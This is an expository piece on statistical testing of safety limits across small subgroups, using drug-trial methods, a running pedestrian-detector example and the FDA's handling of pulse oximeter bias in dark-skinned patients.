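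Researchers rarely try to confirm a subgroup difference in new patients. In five cases where they did, they found no significant difference, and the pooled effects were all smaller than originally claimed. This is a good reason to distrust published subgroup claims. A written plan also provides little protection if nobody outside the company compares it with the final report.

### Should regulators presume that groups are alike?

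Peto responds to the star-sign result by applying the trial's overall result to everyone. Aspirin reduced the risk of death by about a fifth, so a doctor can expect roughly the same proportional reduction in each kind of patient. That would lower a 20% risk by about 4 percentage points and a 5% risk by about 1 point. Peto thinks this estimate is often more reliable than the group's own result, and that many doctors and regulators give "far too much attention" to differences between subgroups.

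Hemmings, in *Science demands subgroups*, defends examining subgroup results because patients and diseases differ, and the biology sometimes gives a specific reason for concern. One of his examples is a trial of melanoma drugs that enrolled patients regardless of their level of PD-1, the protein that one of the drugs, nivolumab, acts on. It is reasonable to ask whether nivolumab works in patients with low levels. Hemmings points out that nobody withheld aspirin from Geminis, and says the danger is misusing subgroup results rather than examining them. Sechidis and colleagues quote another of his arguments, that researchers who routinely dismiss subgroup results will miss every real difference.

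EFPIA, the European drug industry association, objected to the European Medicines Agency's 2014 draft guideline in its *Submission of comments on 'Draft guideline on the investigation of subgroups'* (2014). It complained that the criteria for judging subgroup results were vague and that interaction tests lacked power. It also argued that a poor result in one subgroup should not block a successful drug, just as a good result in one subgroup cannot rescue a failed one. It asked for an exemption for rare side effects, because analysing them by subgroup is "usually done in vain". Speaking for the industry at a workshop that November, Radlmaier and Fletcher asked in *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory trials* (2014) whether a company must demonstrate a benefit in each subgroup, and warned that recruiting enough patients might be impossible for some subgroups.

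In its final guideline, the agency granted part of what the industry wanted. Companies do not have to formally prove a benefit in every important subgroup. The agency also agreed with EFPIA that equal effects have no value in themselves, and that what matters is whether the benefit in a group outweighs the risk. This is close to the standard of sufficiency behind a safety limit.

But the agency still required companies to investigate whether effects are consistent across subgroups. A company can't dismiss a bad result merely because the comparison was unplanned, since that would reward companies for not planning comparisons in groups where the results might be bad. The agency also said that if regulators restrict a drug to one subgroup, they should normally still count a rare but serious side effect as a risk, even if it didn't occur in that subgroup during the trial.

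Both sides have a reasonable case about drugs, but Peto's method would not help with a safety limit. It applies the proportional effect from the whole trial to each group's own risk. In a test of a detector, each group's own risk is unknown, and there is no treatment effect to carry over from one group to another. The results for children in photographs also show that miss rates can differ a great deal between groups.

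The consequences of a mistake differ too. If a regulator wrongly believes that a drug fails in women, women may lose a useful treatment. If a tester wrongly suspects that a detector fails for wheelchair users, the developer has to run a longer test. That is a drawback, especially if the system would have prevented crashes in the meantime, but it doesn't affect only wheelchair users.

EFPIA's complaint about rare events is harder to answer, because missed encounters are rare. A test with as many encounters as ISIS-2 had patients, divided equally among twelve groups, would include about 1,430 in each. Even if the detector missed nobody, the upper confidence bound for each group would be 0.21%, twice the limit in the running example. EFPIA is right that analysing such data by subgroup would achieve little. The solution for a safety limit is to choose the sample size for each group before the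 test begins.

### What a tester can borrow

Trials often use stratified enrolment, in which the organisers recruit or assign patients separately within each group. The European Medicines Agency says that a trial's patients should usually reflect the people who have the disease, so rare groups remain small in the trial. A tester should instead set the same minimum for every group, such as the 11,840 encounters that give the detector in the running example an 80% chance of passing all twenty. Once she has enough encounters with adults, she can stop collecting those and keep looking for wheelchair users.

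She also has to define the groups in advance. Suppose a detector misses 0.15% of children under eight and 0.02% of older children, and the test includes equal numbers of both. The combined miss rate is 0.085%, so children as a whole are within the limit, although those under eight are not. A developer might hide this failure by moving the age boundary after seeing the results. Gao and colleagues found that 87 of 133 published reports had divided all scales like age into categories without justifying the boundaries.

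Testing against a safety limit, however, doesn't require an interaction test. Separate significance tests mislead researchers who want to show that two groups differ, as with the odd and even birthdays. But the tester is making a claim about each group by itself, so she needs to test each one separately against the limit.

Another useful model is the non-inferiority trial, which aims to show that a new treatment is not worse than an established one by more than a set margin. Investigators usually justify the margin in two steps. They first estimate conservatively how much benefit the established treatment provides, because a new treatment that loses all of that benefit may be no better than no treatment. They then decide how much of the benefit it would be acceptable to lose.

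In ISIS-2, aspirin reduced the death rate by 2.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 3.4. A trial comparing a new drug with aspirin would therefore need a margin below 1.5 points. If the investigators wanted to preserve at least half of the benefit, a common choice, the margin would be about 0.8 points. With a margin of 3 points, they could declare a drug non-inferior even if it had no effect.

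As in the test for a safety limit, the whole confidence interval must lie on the right side of a threshold set beforehand. The tester should justify her limit just as carefully, for example from how often attentive human drivers fail to notice a pedestrian in time. She shouldn't only compare each new version with the last. If each version may be 0.02 percentage points worse than its predecessor, a detector's miss rate could rise from 0.02% to 0.12% after five updates, so the detector would exceed the limit despite passing every comparison. In drug trials, statisticians call this problem "biocreep".

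In a blinded trial, the people who plan the analysis don't know which patients received the drug until the data are locked. The equivalent for a detector is a sealed test set of encounters that the developer has never seen. It is easier to spoil than a trial because a developer can run new software on old recordings. Suppose the detector misses five people in 6,294 encounters and the tester reveals which ones. The developer can train the software on those five people and pass a second test on the same recordings, while the miss rate on the road hardly changes. The tester therefore needs new encounters after a failure.

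Someone other than the developer should keep the plan and analyse the results. Sun and colleagues cite evidence that companies whose trials had disappointing main results were more likely than other sponsors to report subgroup analyses. Kasenda's finding about unsupported statements suggests that the developer's own account is not enough. An outside analyst with a dated copy of the plan can check whether a group was dropped from the report or redefined.

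### Trying again until one version passes

These precautions still leave a way for an unsafe system to win approval, which is for the developer to keep returning with new versions. Suppose every version is exactly at the safety limit for the group being tested, and each faces a fresh test with an alpha of 5%. The chance that at least one of k versions passes is

P(at least one approval) = 1 − 0.95^k

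If a developer tests successive versions of an inadequate system, and each version has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 23% after five attempts and 40% after ten. Each test keeps its stated error rate, but the public is exposed to whichever version passes.

The 40% is a worst case. Under the plan that allows two misses in 6,294 encounters, a detector with a miss rate of 0.15% has only a 0.4% chance of passing on one attempt and about a 4% chance over ten. Requiring twenty groups to pass does not remove the danger. Suppose the plan uses 11,840 encounters per group, and the detector is at the limit for children but misses only 0.02% of everyone else. It passes all twenty tests about 4% of the time, so ten attempts give it a 34% chance of a certificate.

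Drug trials have a related problem, because investigators like to check the results while patients are still enrolling. If they test at the 5% level on five evenly spaced occasions, a useless drug has about a 14% chance of passing at least one test. The usual remedy is alpha spending, which the statisticians Gordon Lan and David DeMets introduced in 1983. Investigators decide in advance how much of a total 5% false-positive risk to allow at each check.

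A tester can apply the same idea to successive versions. If attempt number k has an alpha of α_k, then

P(any false approval) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + …

She only has to keep the sum at or below 5%. She could allow ten attempts at 0.5% each, or start at 2.5% and halve the amount each time. The halving schedule allows unlimited attempts, because 2.5% + 1.25% + 0.625% and so on never exceeds 5%. The table shows how many encounters without a miss each schedule requires in one group.

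| Attempt | Equal shares: alpha | Encounters | Halving: alpha | Encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 5,296 | 2.5% | 3,688 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 5,296 | 1.25% | 4,380 |
| 3 | 0.5% | 5,296 | 0.625% | 5,073 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 5,296 | 0.16% | 6,459 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 5,296 | 0.005% | 9,923 |

Under halving, each failed attempt adds about 693 encounters to the next test. An uneven schedule can be even easier on a developer who starts with a good system, because most of the extra encounters are required only for repeat attempts. If the first attempt uses 4% of the budget, a plan that allows two misses needs about 6,600 encounters instead of 6,294, and the detector in the running example has an 85% chance of passing. A second attempt at 0.5% would then need about 12,590 encounters, with four misses allowed, for an 89% chance.

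The tester doesn't have to divide α_k among the twenty groups if she requires all of them to pass. The risk of false approval on attempt k is still at most α_k. This holds only if she tests every version on all twenty groups. If a developer could keep nineteen old passes and retest only the group that failed, the tester wouldn't notice if an update helped wheelchair users but harmed children.

Alpha spending can also make it legitimate to extend a single test. Stopping after 2,995 encounters without a miss, or continuing to 4,742 after exactly one, gave an unsafe detector a 7.6% chance of approval. The tester can fix this by splitting the permitted 5% chance of wrong approval into 3% for the first stage and 2% for the second. She approves the detector if it misses nobody in 3,505 encounters. If it misses exactly one person, she continues to 5,165 and approves it only if there are no more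 misses. A detector at the limit now passes 5% of the time. The detector in the running example passes 75% of the time, as it would with a fixed plan of 4,742 encounters that allows one miss. In about half of all tests, it passes at the first stage.

There is a case for giving a redesigned detector a new budget, as a new drug would get, because a real repair should not be penalized for the earlier version's failures. But if every update counted as a new product, the developer could reset the budget at will, so the regulator would have to say in advance how large a change qualifies. The regulator would also need a public register of attempts, because a developer could otherwise take ten versions to ten different testing companies and show each company only one. Private tests during development don't need to count. They may help the developer find a better version, but they don't make a given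 unsafe version more likely to pass a sealed test.

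## What happened when a medical sensor was tested on too few dark-skinned people?

A pulse oximeter, usually clipped to a finger, estimates how much oxygen a person's blood is carrying. Since 2013 the FDA has recommended that manufacturers include dark-skinned people when they test a new model, but two are enough in a small study. Hospital researchers have since found that several oximeters in routine use read too high in dark-skinned patients, so doctors and patients can overlook dangerously low oxygen. In January 2025 the FDA proposed a much stricter test, which was still a draft in October 2026.

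### How the device reads oxygen through skin

Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, absorbs light differently when it is carrying oxygen. An oximeter uses this difference to estimate oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. It shines red and infrared light through the finger and measures how much comes out. Each heartbeat pushes extra arterial blood into the finger, so part of the signal rises and falls with the pulse. Skin, bone and veins absorb a nearly constant amount. The device compares the pulsing part with the steady part for both colours of light:

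ratio = (pulsing red / steady red) / (pulsing infrared / steady infrared)

The sensor then looks up the ratio in a stored table to find the blood oxygen saturation, as the FDA explained to an expert panel in 2024. Manufacturers compile the table by comparing readings from healthy volunteers with samples of their blood, according to Open Critical Care's *Oxygen FAQ*.

The effect of skin colour doesn't cancel out completely, although in principle it should, because the pigment melanin dims the pulsing and steady parts by the same proportion. One likely reason is that the device's lamps emit a band of wavelengths and melanin absorbs the shorter ones more strongly, so the light that reaches the blood in dark skin has a slightly different mix of wavelengths. If few of the volunteers whose measurements were used to make the table had dark skin, the table will not correct for this.

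Researchers first reported nearly 40 years ago that pulse oximeters overestimate blood oxygen saturation in dark-skinned people, according to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. In *Effects of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy at low saturation*, Bickler, Feiner and Severinghaus (2005) tested three oximeters on volunteers whose true saturation they had lowered to 60–70%. The oximeters read too high by an average of 3.6 percentage points in dark-skinned people and 0.4 points in light-skinned people. The gap between the two groups ranged from 2.4 to 4.3 points, depending on the make.

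### Two people out of ten

Eight years later, the FDA issued the recommendation that still applies, *Pulse Oximeters* (2013). It recommends that manufacturers test at least ten healthy people and collect at least 200 readings, each paired with a blood sample. At least two of the people, or 15% of the sample, whichever is larger, should be "darkly pigmented". *Comparative analysis of signal accuracy of three SpO2 monitors* describes a study of 28 people that followed this rule, which for a sample of that size would have required five darkly pigmented people.

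The manufacturer then pools all the readings into one score, the root mean square error, or Arms:

Arms = square root of the average of (oximeter reading − blood value)²

The limit was 3 points. According to a 2023 FDA discussion paper, a score of 3 means that roughly two-thirds of readings are within 3 points of the blood value and 95% are within 6.

Like an overall miss rate, this pooled score can hide bad results for a small group. If eight light-skinned people have an Arms of 2 points, the device can pass with an Arms of up to about 5.4 for the two dark-skinned people, because √(0.8 × 2² + 0.2 × 5.4²) is about 3. In a study of 20 people, three of them dark-skinned, the device could pass with an Arms of up to 6.1 for those three if the light-skinned result stayed the same.

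Comparing the two groups directly would not have helped much. Suppose a device's average error varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 1.5 points (an invented figure). If we compare two dark-skinned people with eight others, the margin of error for the difference is about 2.7 points. If the device reads 1.5 points higher in dark-skinned people, a significance test will detect this only about 20% of the time. Taking more readings from the same two people adds little, just as more frames of the same pedestrian do.

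Testing only two people may also miss a fault that affects only part of the group. If a device fails badly in one dark-skinned person in four, there is a 56% chance that neither of two dark-skinned volunteers will be affected. The manufacturer would need 11 dark-skinned volunteers for a 95% chance of including at least one person who is.

The FDA had also not settled who counts as darkly pigmented. In *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia*, researchers classified the same volunteers by eye and with an instrument that measures skin colour. Every oximeter had been tested on enough dark-skinned people to satisfy the FDA when skin colour was judged by eye, but only two of the 11 had when it was measured with the instrument.

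Many manufacturers may not have followed even this non-binding recommendation. Sleep Review describes a study of the summaries the FDA publishes when it clears an oximeter for sale. Only 25% of those since 2016 contained any of 17 terms for race, ethnicity or skin colour, compared with 4.1% before the 2013 guidance. Some companies may have tested dark-skinned people without mentioning it, but a doctor could not tell from the summary.

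### Low oxygen that nobody noticed

In 2020 Michael Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with blood tests from American hospital patients to look for "occult hypoxaemia", in which the oximeter reading is reassuring but the blood test shows dangerously low oxygen. They found it in up to 17% of Black patients, roughly three times the rate in white patients, according to HospiMedica's *Adaptive Pulse Oximeter Improves Oxygen Measurement Across Skin Tones*.

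Race is only a rough guide to skin colour, so later researchers measured skin colour directly. In EquiOx, a hospital study described by the American College of Cardiology (2025), 21% of patients were Black according to their medical records, but only 14% had darkly pigmented skin when it was measured with an instrument. The oximeters read too low on average, yet they read too high in 20% of observations. An average error can therefore look harmless even when many readings are dangerously too high.

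The most detailed evidence comes from England, where the National Health Service gave people with COVID-19 oximeters to use at home. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) tested five of these models on 903 intensive-care patients, with 11,018 paired readings. Each model was used on 50 to 75 patients in the darkest skin-tone category. Readings were only 0.6 to 1.5 points higher for patients with dark skin than for those with light skin, depending on the model.

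The difference in missed cases was much larger. The health service told patients to seek medical help if their reading was 94% or lower. Among dark-skinned patients whose true saturation was 92% or lower, the oximeters read above 94% between 7.6% and 62.2% of the time, depending on the model. Among light-skinned patients, the range was 1.2% to 26.9%. Each model's rate was 2.3 to 7.1 times as high in dark-skinned patients as in light-skinned patients.

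A small shift can do this because many patients are close to the threshold. If a patient's true saturation is 91% and an oximeter's readings scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 2 points, the oximeter will read above 94% about 7% of the time. If it reads 1.5 points higher in dark skin, that share rises to 23% for a dark-skinned patient, but the device's Arms rises only from 2 to 2.5. It would meet the FDA's limit of 3 even if the manufacturer tested it only on dark-skinned people.

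*The accuracy of pulse oximetry in measuring oxygen saturation*, a 2022 review, combined data on 221 people with dark skin and found that oximeters read 1.11 percentage points too high on average. Yet their Arms, the accuracy score the FDA had chosen, was 1.88, well within the limit. Testing too few dark-skinned volunteers was therefore only part of the problem, because Arms is also a poor measure of how often an oximeter misses low oxygen.

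The problem is worse when blood flow is weak. *Low Perfusion and Missed Diagnosis of Hypoxemia by Pulse Oximetry* describes tests of two widely used hospital oximeters on 146 healthy people, 43 of them with dark skin. When blood flow in the finger was weak, the oximeters missed low oxygen in 1.1% of cases for people with light skin, 8.2% for those with medium skin and 21.1% for those with dark skin. Weak blood flow is common in very ill patients but uncommon in healthy laboratory volunteers.

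Some oximeters do much better. *Assessment of skin pigmentation-related bias in pulse oximetry readings among adults* pools nine studies of one device, with over 10,000 data points. The only significant gap in average error between dark and light skin was 0.28 points. Another difference had a p-value below 5%, but the researchers dismissed it after a Bonferroni correction. That correction makes it easier to conclude that groups are alike, so the small gap is better evidence for this device than the lack of other significant differences.

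### What the FDA proposed in 2025

The FDA warned the public about oximeters and skin colour in February 2021 and consulted expert panels in 2022 and 2024. Its 2025 draft, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, recommends testing at least 150 healthy adults and collecting at least 3,000 paired readings at saturations from 70% to 100%.

Researchers would first match each volunteer's forehead to the Monk Skin Tone scale, a chart of ten shades. At least a quarter of the volunteers must fall in each of three bands: shades 1–4, 5–7 and 8–10. A study of 150 people therefore needs at least 38 in the darkest band. Men and women must each make up at least 40% of every band.

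Because people judge shades differently, researchers would also use an instrument to measure the skin's lightness (L*) and yellowness (b*). From these they calculate the individual typology angle, or ITA, which is lower for darker skin:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*), in degrees

At least half of the volunteers in the darkest band must have an ITA of −50° or lower, so a manufacturer can't fill the band with people whose skin is only just dark enough to qualify. For comparison, Martin and colleagues classed anyone below −30° as dark.

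The device then has to meet three criteria:

1. Its Arms for all volunteers together is below 3 points.
2. The largest gap in average error between any two bands is below 3.5 points when true saturation is 70–85%, and below 1.5 points when it is higher.
3. The gap in average error associated with a 100-degree difference in ITA, measured where the sensor touches the skin, is within the same margins.

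The manufacturer must show with 95% confidence that the device meets each criterion. As in a non-inferiority trial, the whole confidence interval has to lie within the margin. The manufacturer doesn't need to correct for multiple tests, because the device has to meet all three criteria.

Other recommendations close common loopholes. Volunteers who helped the manufacturer build the device's table shouldn't take part in the test, much as a developer shouldn't test a detector on its training images. The analysis should account for everyone who enrolled, including people with missing readings.

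The draft limits the gap between bands but sets no separate accuracy limit for the darkest one. Its margins are also wide compared with the errors that matter in hospitals. The five oximeters in the English study had average gaps of 1.5 points or less, yet they missed low oxygen several times as often in dark-skinned patients. A device with a similar gap could meet the FDA's margins if the manufacturer tested enough people.

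The FDA's proposal is even less rigorous for weak blood flow. The agency suggests checking accuracy under these conditions with an electronic simulator in place of a finger, although it says in the same document that such simulators are "not suitable for evaluating SpO2 accuracy". (SpO2 is the oximeter's estimate of saturation.) A manufacturer could follow this advice without testing the oximeter on anyone who has both dark skin and weak blood flow.

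The FDA has been slow to finish the guidance. In October 2023 the planned draft was on the agency's top-priority list, according to RAPS (2023), a professional body for regulatory specialists. Three years later, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it was only a second-tier priority for the next twelve months. The agency was taking comments on those priorities until 30 November 2026, so a final version before the end of the year seems unlikely. The rule of two people in ten still applies until the guidance is final.

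### Thirty-four oximeters under four rules

In *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment*, Hughes, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 34 oximeters on healthy adults and checked them against existing and expected rules. Some of these rules come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which was revising its oximeter standard. The results below are for groups of 24 volunteers, at least a quarter of them with dark skin.

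| Rule | Oximeters that passed, out of 34 |
|---|---|
| ISO 2017 (Arms of 4 points or less) | 28 |
| FDA 2013 (Arms of 3 points or less) | 22 |
| Expected ISO revision (Arms and gap between skin tones) | 21 |
| Expected FDA rule | 1 |

These results don't show that 33 of the 34 devices are unsafe for dark-skinned people. Only 11 read higher in dark skin than in light skin across the full range of saturations. The FDA was proposing groups of 150, and a group of 24 may be too small to show that even a good device meets the margins. If the standard deviation between people is 1.5 points, as assumed earlier, comparing six people with six others gives a margin of error of about 1.9 points. That is too wide to show that a device's gap is below 1.5 points, even if the device has no gap. Comparing 38 people with 38 others reduces the margin of error to about 0.7 points. Hughes and colleagues found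 that more devices passed when the groups were larger.

They also used a computer to draw many different groups from their volunteers, and found that 18 of the 34 devices could pass or fail depending on who was in the group. A manufacturer could therefore cheat by repeating a small study with different volunteers until its device passes. If a borderline device has a 50% chance of passing each study, it has an 88% chance of passing at least one of three. The regulator needs to know about the failed attempts, as it does with successive versions of a pedestrian detector.

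### Is 150 people too many?

Manufacturers objected strongly to the FDA's draft. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders*, summarises comments from the oximeter maker Medtronic and two industry groups, AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association (MDMA). All three wanted the FDA to follow the revised ISO standard. The 2025 draft of that standard requires testing on 24 people, including six in the darkest three Monk shades and six in the lightest band, according to *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*.

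MDMA called 150 arbitrary and said the FDA had derived it from "the dataset of a borderline performing device". The complaint has some merit, because testing a good device takes far fewer people than testing a borderline one, just as testing a good pedestrian detector takes fewer encounters. The table shows roughly how many people each of two bands must contain for an 80% chance of proving that the gap is below 1.5 points, again with a standard deviation of 1.5.

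| True gap in average error | People needed in each band |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| 0.5 points | 35 |
| 1 point | 140 |

Dividing 150 people equally gives 50 in each band, which is more than a very good device needs but far too few for a borderline one. If people varied less, with a standard deviation of 1 point, the required numbers would all fall by more than half. It would make sense for the FDA to require the proof and let manufacturers choose the sample size in advance. The draft already partly allows this, since studies can adjust their size as data come in. By the same calculation, the ISO alternative's six people in a band are too few even for a device with no gap.

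The industry groups also warned about cost and access. The test involves lowering volunteers' oxygen while drawing arterial blood, and AdvaMed said that commercial laboratories lacked the capacity to run such large studies for the whole American market. This could cause shortages, particularly of oximeters for newborns. AdvaMed added that companies might avoid the test by selling oximeters as "wellness" products, which the FDA does not review. These objections are serious because a shortage would also harm dark-skinned patients, and an unreviewed oximeter may be worse than the one it replaces.

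The FDA expects some existing oximeters to meet the new criteria without major changes and intends to review data on them within 30 days (Undark, 2025). It also proposed a label for devices shown to be accurate across skin tones and a public list of the devices it had reviewed. But a quick review doesn't solve the shortage of laboratories. The draft's suggestion that manufacturers could use data from ordinary medical practice may help more for oximeters already on sale, because hospitals already take blood samples from many patients wearing an oximeter.

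The American Medical Association wanted the FDA to go further. It complained that a manufacturer could say it had tested a device across skin tones without disclosing that the device performed worse on some of them, and it asked for warning labels on oximeters with a known bias. Michael Lipnick, a co-author of the 34-oximeter study, and his colleagues welcomed the draft but argued that without refinement it could cause unintended harm, according to Medical Brief.

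### The FDA's draft on AI devices

On the day it issued the oximeter draft, the FDA also published draft guidance on medical devices that use AI, according to National Law Review's *FDA Dumps Trio of Device-Related Guidances Prior to Administration Change*. The agency recommends that manufacturers address bias throughout a device's life, from design and evaluation to monitoring after sale, according to Medical Device Developments. This includes checking how well the device works in relevant groups of patients, such as those defined by age, sex or race.

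The draft AI guidance covers many kinds of device, so it could hardly set one sample size or margin for all of them. The oximeter draft specifies 150 people and a maximum gap, but manufacturers of AI devices have to choose and justify their own numbers. The AI guidance was also unfinished in October 2026, though Taylor reported that completing it was one of the FDA's top priorities for the next twelve months.

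## What can be done when a group is too rare to test?

A fleet of 100 cars would need more than three years on the street to record the 6,294 encounters with wheelchair users that the two-miss plan requires. A tester who can't wait that long and has no crash records to consult can stage encounters on a test site, draw on results for other groups, or simulate wheelchair users. Staged encounters can support a certificate if the site is at least as difficult for the detector as the street. Simulations and results for other groups can rarely replace real encounters, because a detector that works well in the simulator and for everyone else may still fail this group.

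### Bringing the group to the test

Staging the encounters would probably take much less time than finding the volunteers. If each wheelchair user takes part ten times and each person's results are slightly correlated, the test needs about 910 volunteers and 9,100 encounters. Five cars that each approach a volunteer every three minutes for eight hours a day would record 800 encounters a day and finish in about twelve working days. The test need not endanger the volunteers, because a human can drive and stop the car while the software records what it detects.

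The tester has to assume that the detector misses people on the test track as often as it would on the street. But a test track has few parked cars, shop windows or crowds. The volunteers may also not be typical of wheelchair users. If the tester recruits through a wheelchair basketball club, she will see many light sports chairs and few heavy powered ones.

Reweighting can correct some of these differences. The tester calculates the miss rate separately for each condition, then averages the rates, weighting each by how common that condition is on the street. In this invented example, 30% of street encounters happen at night, but only 10% of the staged ones did.

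| | Share on the street | Staged encounters | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 70% | 5,400 | 1 | 0.019% |
| Night | 30% | 600 | 3 | 0.5% |

The raw miss rate is 4 in 6,000, or 0.067%, which is below the limit of 0.1%. The reweighted rate is 0.7 × 0.019% + 0.3 × 0.5%, or 0.16%, which is above it. Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because it depends heavily on the 600 night-time encounters. The 6,000 encounters provide roughly as much information as 4,150 collected in the right proportions.

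Reweighting can't correct for a condition that is missing from the test, or for a factor that nobody recorded, such as low sun behind the person. Suppose 5% of street encounters happen in heavy rain and none of the staged ones do. If the detector misses more than 2% of people in heavy rain, its overall miss rate exceeds 0.1% even if it never misses anyone in dry weather. To rule that out, the tester needs at least 149 encounters in heavy rain without a miss, and this would leave no allowance for misses in dry weather.

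A safer approach is to make the test site harder than the street, with more darkness, clutter and partly hidden people. The tester then only has to assume that the site is no easier than the street, which is easier to defend than assuming the two match exactly. The drawback is that a detector that works well on the street may fail the test.

She can partly check this assumption by comparing the distances at which the detector first finds people on the site and on the street. Distances vary continuously, so she needs far fewer encounters than she would to compare rare misses. If the distances have a standard deviation of 15 metres, 300 street encounters give an average accurate to within about 1.7 metres. If the detector finds wheelchair users at 60 metres on the site but at 45 metres on the street, the site is too easy. Similar averages would be reassuring, but they wouldn't rule out a rare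 failure that happens only on the street.

### Pooling small groups with large ones

Statistical borrowing needs no new encounters. Its simplest form, partial pooling, moves each group's raw miss rate towards the average for all groups, and moves small groups furthest. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, give a standard formula:

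estimate = average + w × (raw rate − average), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here σ² is the variance that chance produces in the group's raw rate, and τ² is the variance of the true rates between groups. The analyst works in four steps:

1. Calculate the raw rate for every group.
2. Work out how much those rates would vary by chance if every group had the same true rate.
3. Subtract this from the variation actually observed, which leaves an estimate of τ².
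4. Calculate w for each group and apply the formula.

Suppose the average miss rate is 1% and true rates differ between groups with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. For a group of 50 people with a raw miss rate of 4%, w is only 0.11, so the estimate is 1.3%. If the group had 5,000 people and the same raw rate, w would be 0.93 and the estimate would be 3.8%.

Pooling data across groups makes estimates more accurate on average because raw rates for small groups are erratic. It introduces some bias, but it usually reduces random error by more than the bias it adds.

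Herlihy and colleagues' own method, structured regression, also uses the traits that groups share. To estimate a rate for elderly Hispanic women, it draws on results for elderly people, Hispanic people and women, and it can include other information, such as patients' medical histories. It also has a term for each exact combination of traits, with a penalty that keeps the term near zero unless the data strongly support a different value. The method returns the raw rates if there is no penalty and gives every group the same rate if the penalty is very large.

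Researchers tested structured regression on software that predicts which diabetes patients will soon return to hospital. They treated 73,988 admissions as the whole population, so they knew the true rates, and drew 20 samples of 5,000 admissions. They divided each sample into 32 groups by race, age and sex, and almost half of the groups had fewer than 25 members. Structured regression was much more accurate than the raw rates, especially for groups of 25 or fewer, and simple partial pooling did about as well as structured regression.

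The confidence intervals improved much less. Those from structured regression were at most 20% narrower than the standard ones, which is roughly the benefit of increasing a group from 25 people to 39. If a detector missed none of 25 people, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 11%, and with 39 people it would be 7.4%. A better estimate for a small group is useful, but a certificate depends on the upper bound, and both bounds are far above 0.1%.

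Herlihy and colleagues detected no difference between groups in the share of returning patients whom the software failed to flag, the study's closest measure to a miss rate. They concluded that the samples were too small to show whether the groups differed.

*Model-based metrics* (Miller, Gatys and colleagues, 2021) describes a slightly older method that uses the software's scores as well as data from other groups. It fits a statistical model to the scores and calculates error rates from that model. This could show when a pedestrian detector is close to missing people. If the detector finds all 50 wheelchair users in a test but gives most of them scores just above its threshold, the tester still has reason to worry.

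But to turn such scores into a miss rate, she has to assume a shape for their distribution. Suppose the average score is 3.5 standard deviations above the threshold. If scores follow the normal distribution, the detector misses 0.02% of people. If they follow a distribution with the same average and spread but somewhat more extreme values (a t distribution with five degrees of freedom), it misses 0.3%. With 50 people, the tester often couldn't tell which shape was right, so she wouldn't know whether the miss rate was well within the limit or three times the limit.

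Miller and colleagues also found the largest gains in accuracy for small groups, but their method's confidence intervals were unreliable. On hospital data, most versions of the method produced 95% intervals for the false-alarm rate that contained the true value only about half the time. Intervals from the raw data did little better, at 58%. Miller and colleagues call their method only slightly overconfident, which seems generous. When Herlihy and colleagues tested it, its intervals again contained the true value much less often than they should. Miller and colleagues sensibly advise returning to the raw estimates if the model fits a group badly, but the fit is hard to check in a small group.

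### When the borrowed data outweigh the group's own

A Bayesian analysis starts with a "prior", a probability distribution that describes what the analyst believes before the test, and updates it with the results. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) explains that for outcomes with two possible values, such as a miss or a detection, the prior can work like a set of imaginary earlier results. The number of imaginary results is the prior's effective sample size.

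Suppose a detector misses two of 50 wheelchair users, a raw rate of 4%. The tester's prior comes from other groups and is worth 1,000 encounters with a miss rate of 0.2%, or two misses. The new estimate is

(2 + 2) / (1,000 + 50) = 0.38%

Borrowing reduces the estimate by a factor of ten and lowers the 95% upper bound from 12% to about 0.7%. If the detector works as well for wheelchair users as for everyone else, the two misses were bad luck and the new figures are improvements. But if the detector has trouble with wheelchairs, borrowing has hidden its worse performance for wheelchair users.

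The tester can check whether the results contradict the prior. A detector with a miss rate of 0.2% would miss two or more people out of 50 only about 0.5% of the time, so she should doubt the prior after a result like that. A single miss would be weaker evidence against the prior, since the same detector would miss at least one person about 10% of the time.

A stronger prior can make the group's own results almost irrelevant. For example, the tester might borrow the equivalent of 6,000 encounters at a miss rate of 0.02%, and approve the detector if there is at least a 95% probability that its miss rate for wheelchair users is below 0.1%. The prior alone puts this probability at 99.6%, and it is still 98% after one miss in 50 encounters with wheelchair users. A detector that misses 2% of wheelchair users, twenty times the limit, would pass this 50-encounter test 74% of the time.

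The usual safeguard is to discount the prior, but this may not be enough. If she reduces the prior to 600 encounters at the same miss rate, it still gives a 94% probability that the detector is safe. About 85 encounters without a miss would then be enough for approval, compared with 2,995 when she borrows nothing.

### Why regulators accept borrowing for drugs

Medical researchers can borrow evidence from other groups or earlier trials when a disease has too few patients for an ordinary trial. Without borrowing, children may also have to wait years for a drug that already works in adults. The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) describes several cases. For two diabetes drugs, empagliflozin and linagliptin, reviewers accepted supporting analyses that borrowed from adult data to assess the effect in children. They judged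 the adult results relevant because type 2 diabetes has similar biology in children, although it progresses differently. The agency also approved Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections, after a trial whose main analysis included data from an earlier trial of the same product.

Ji reports that companies must justify borrowing in advance, protect against conflict between the prior and the new data, and examine how the design would perform in a range of scenarios. In some cases the FDA may agree that a trial need not keep to a conventional false-positive rate. A company must show that its use of earlier data will not bias the results, according to *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

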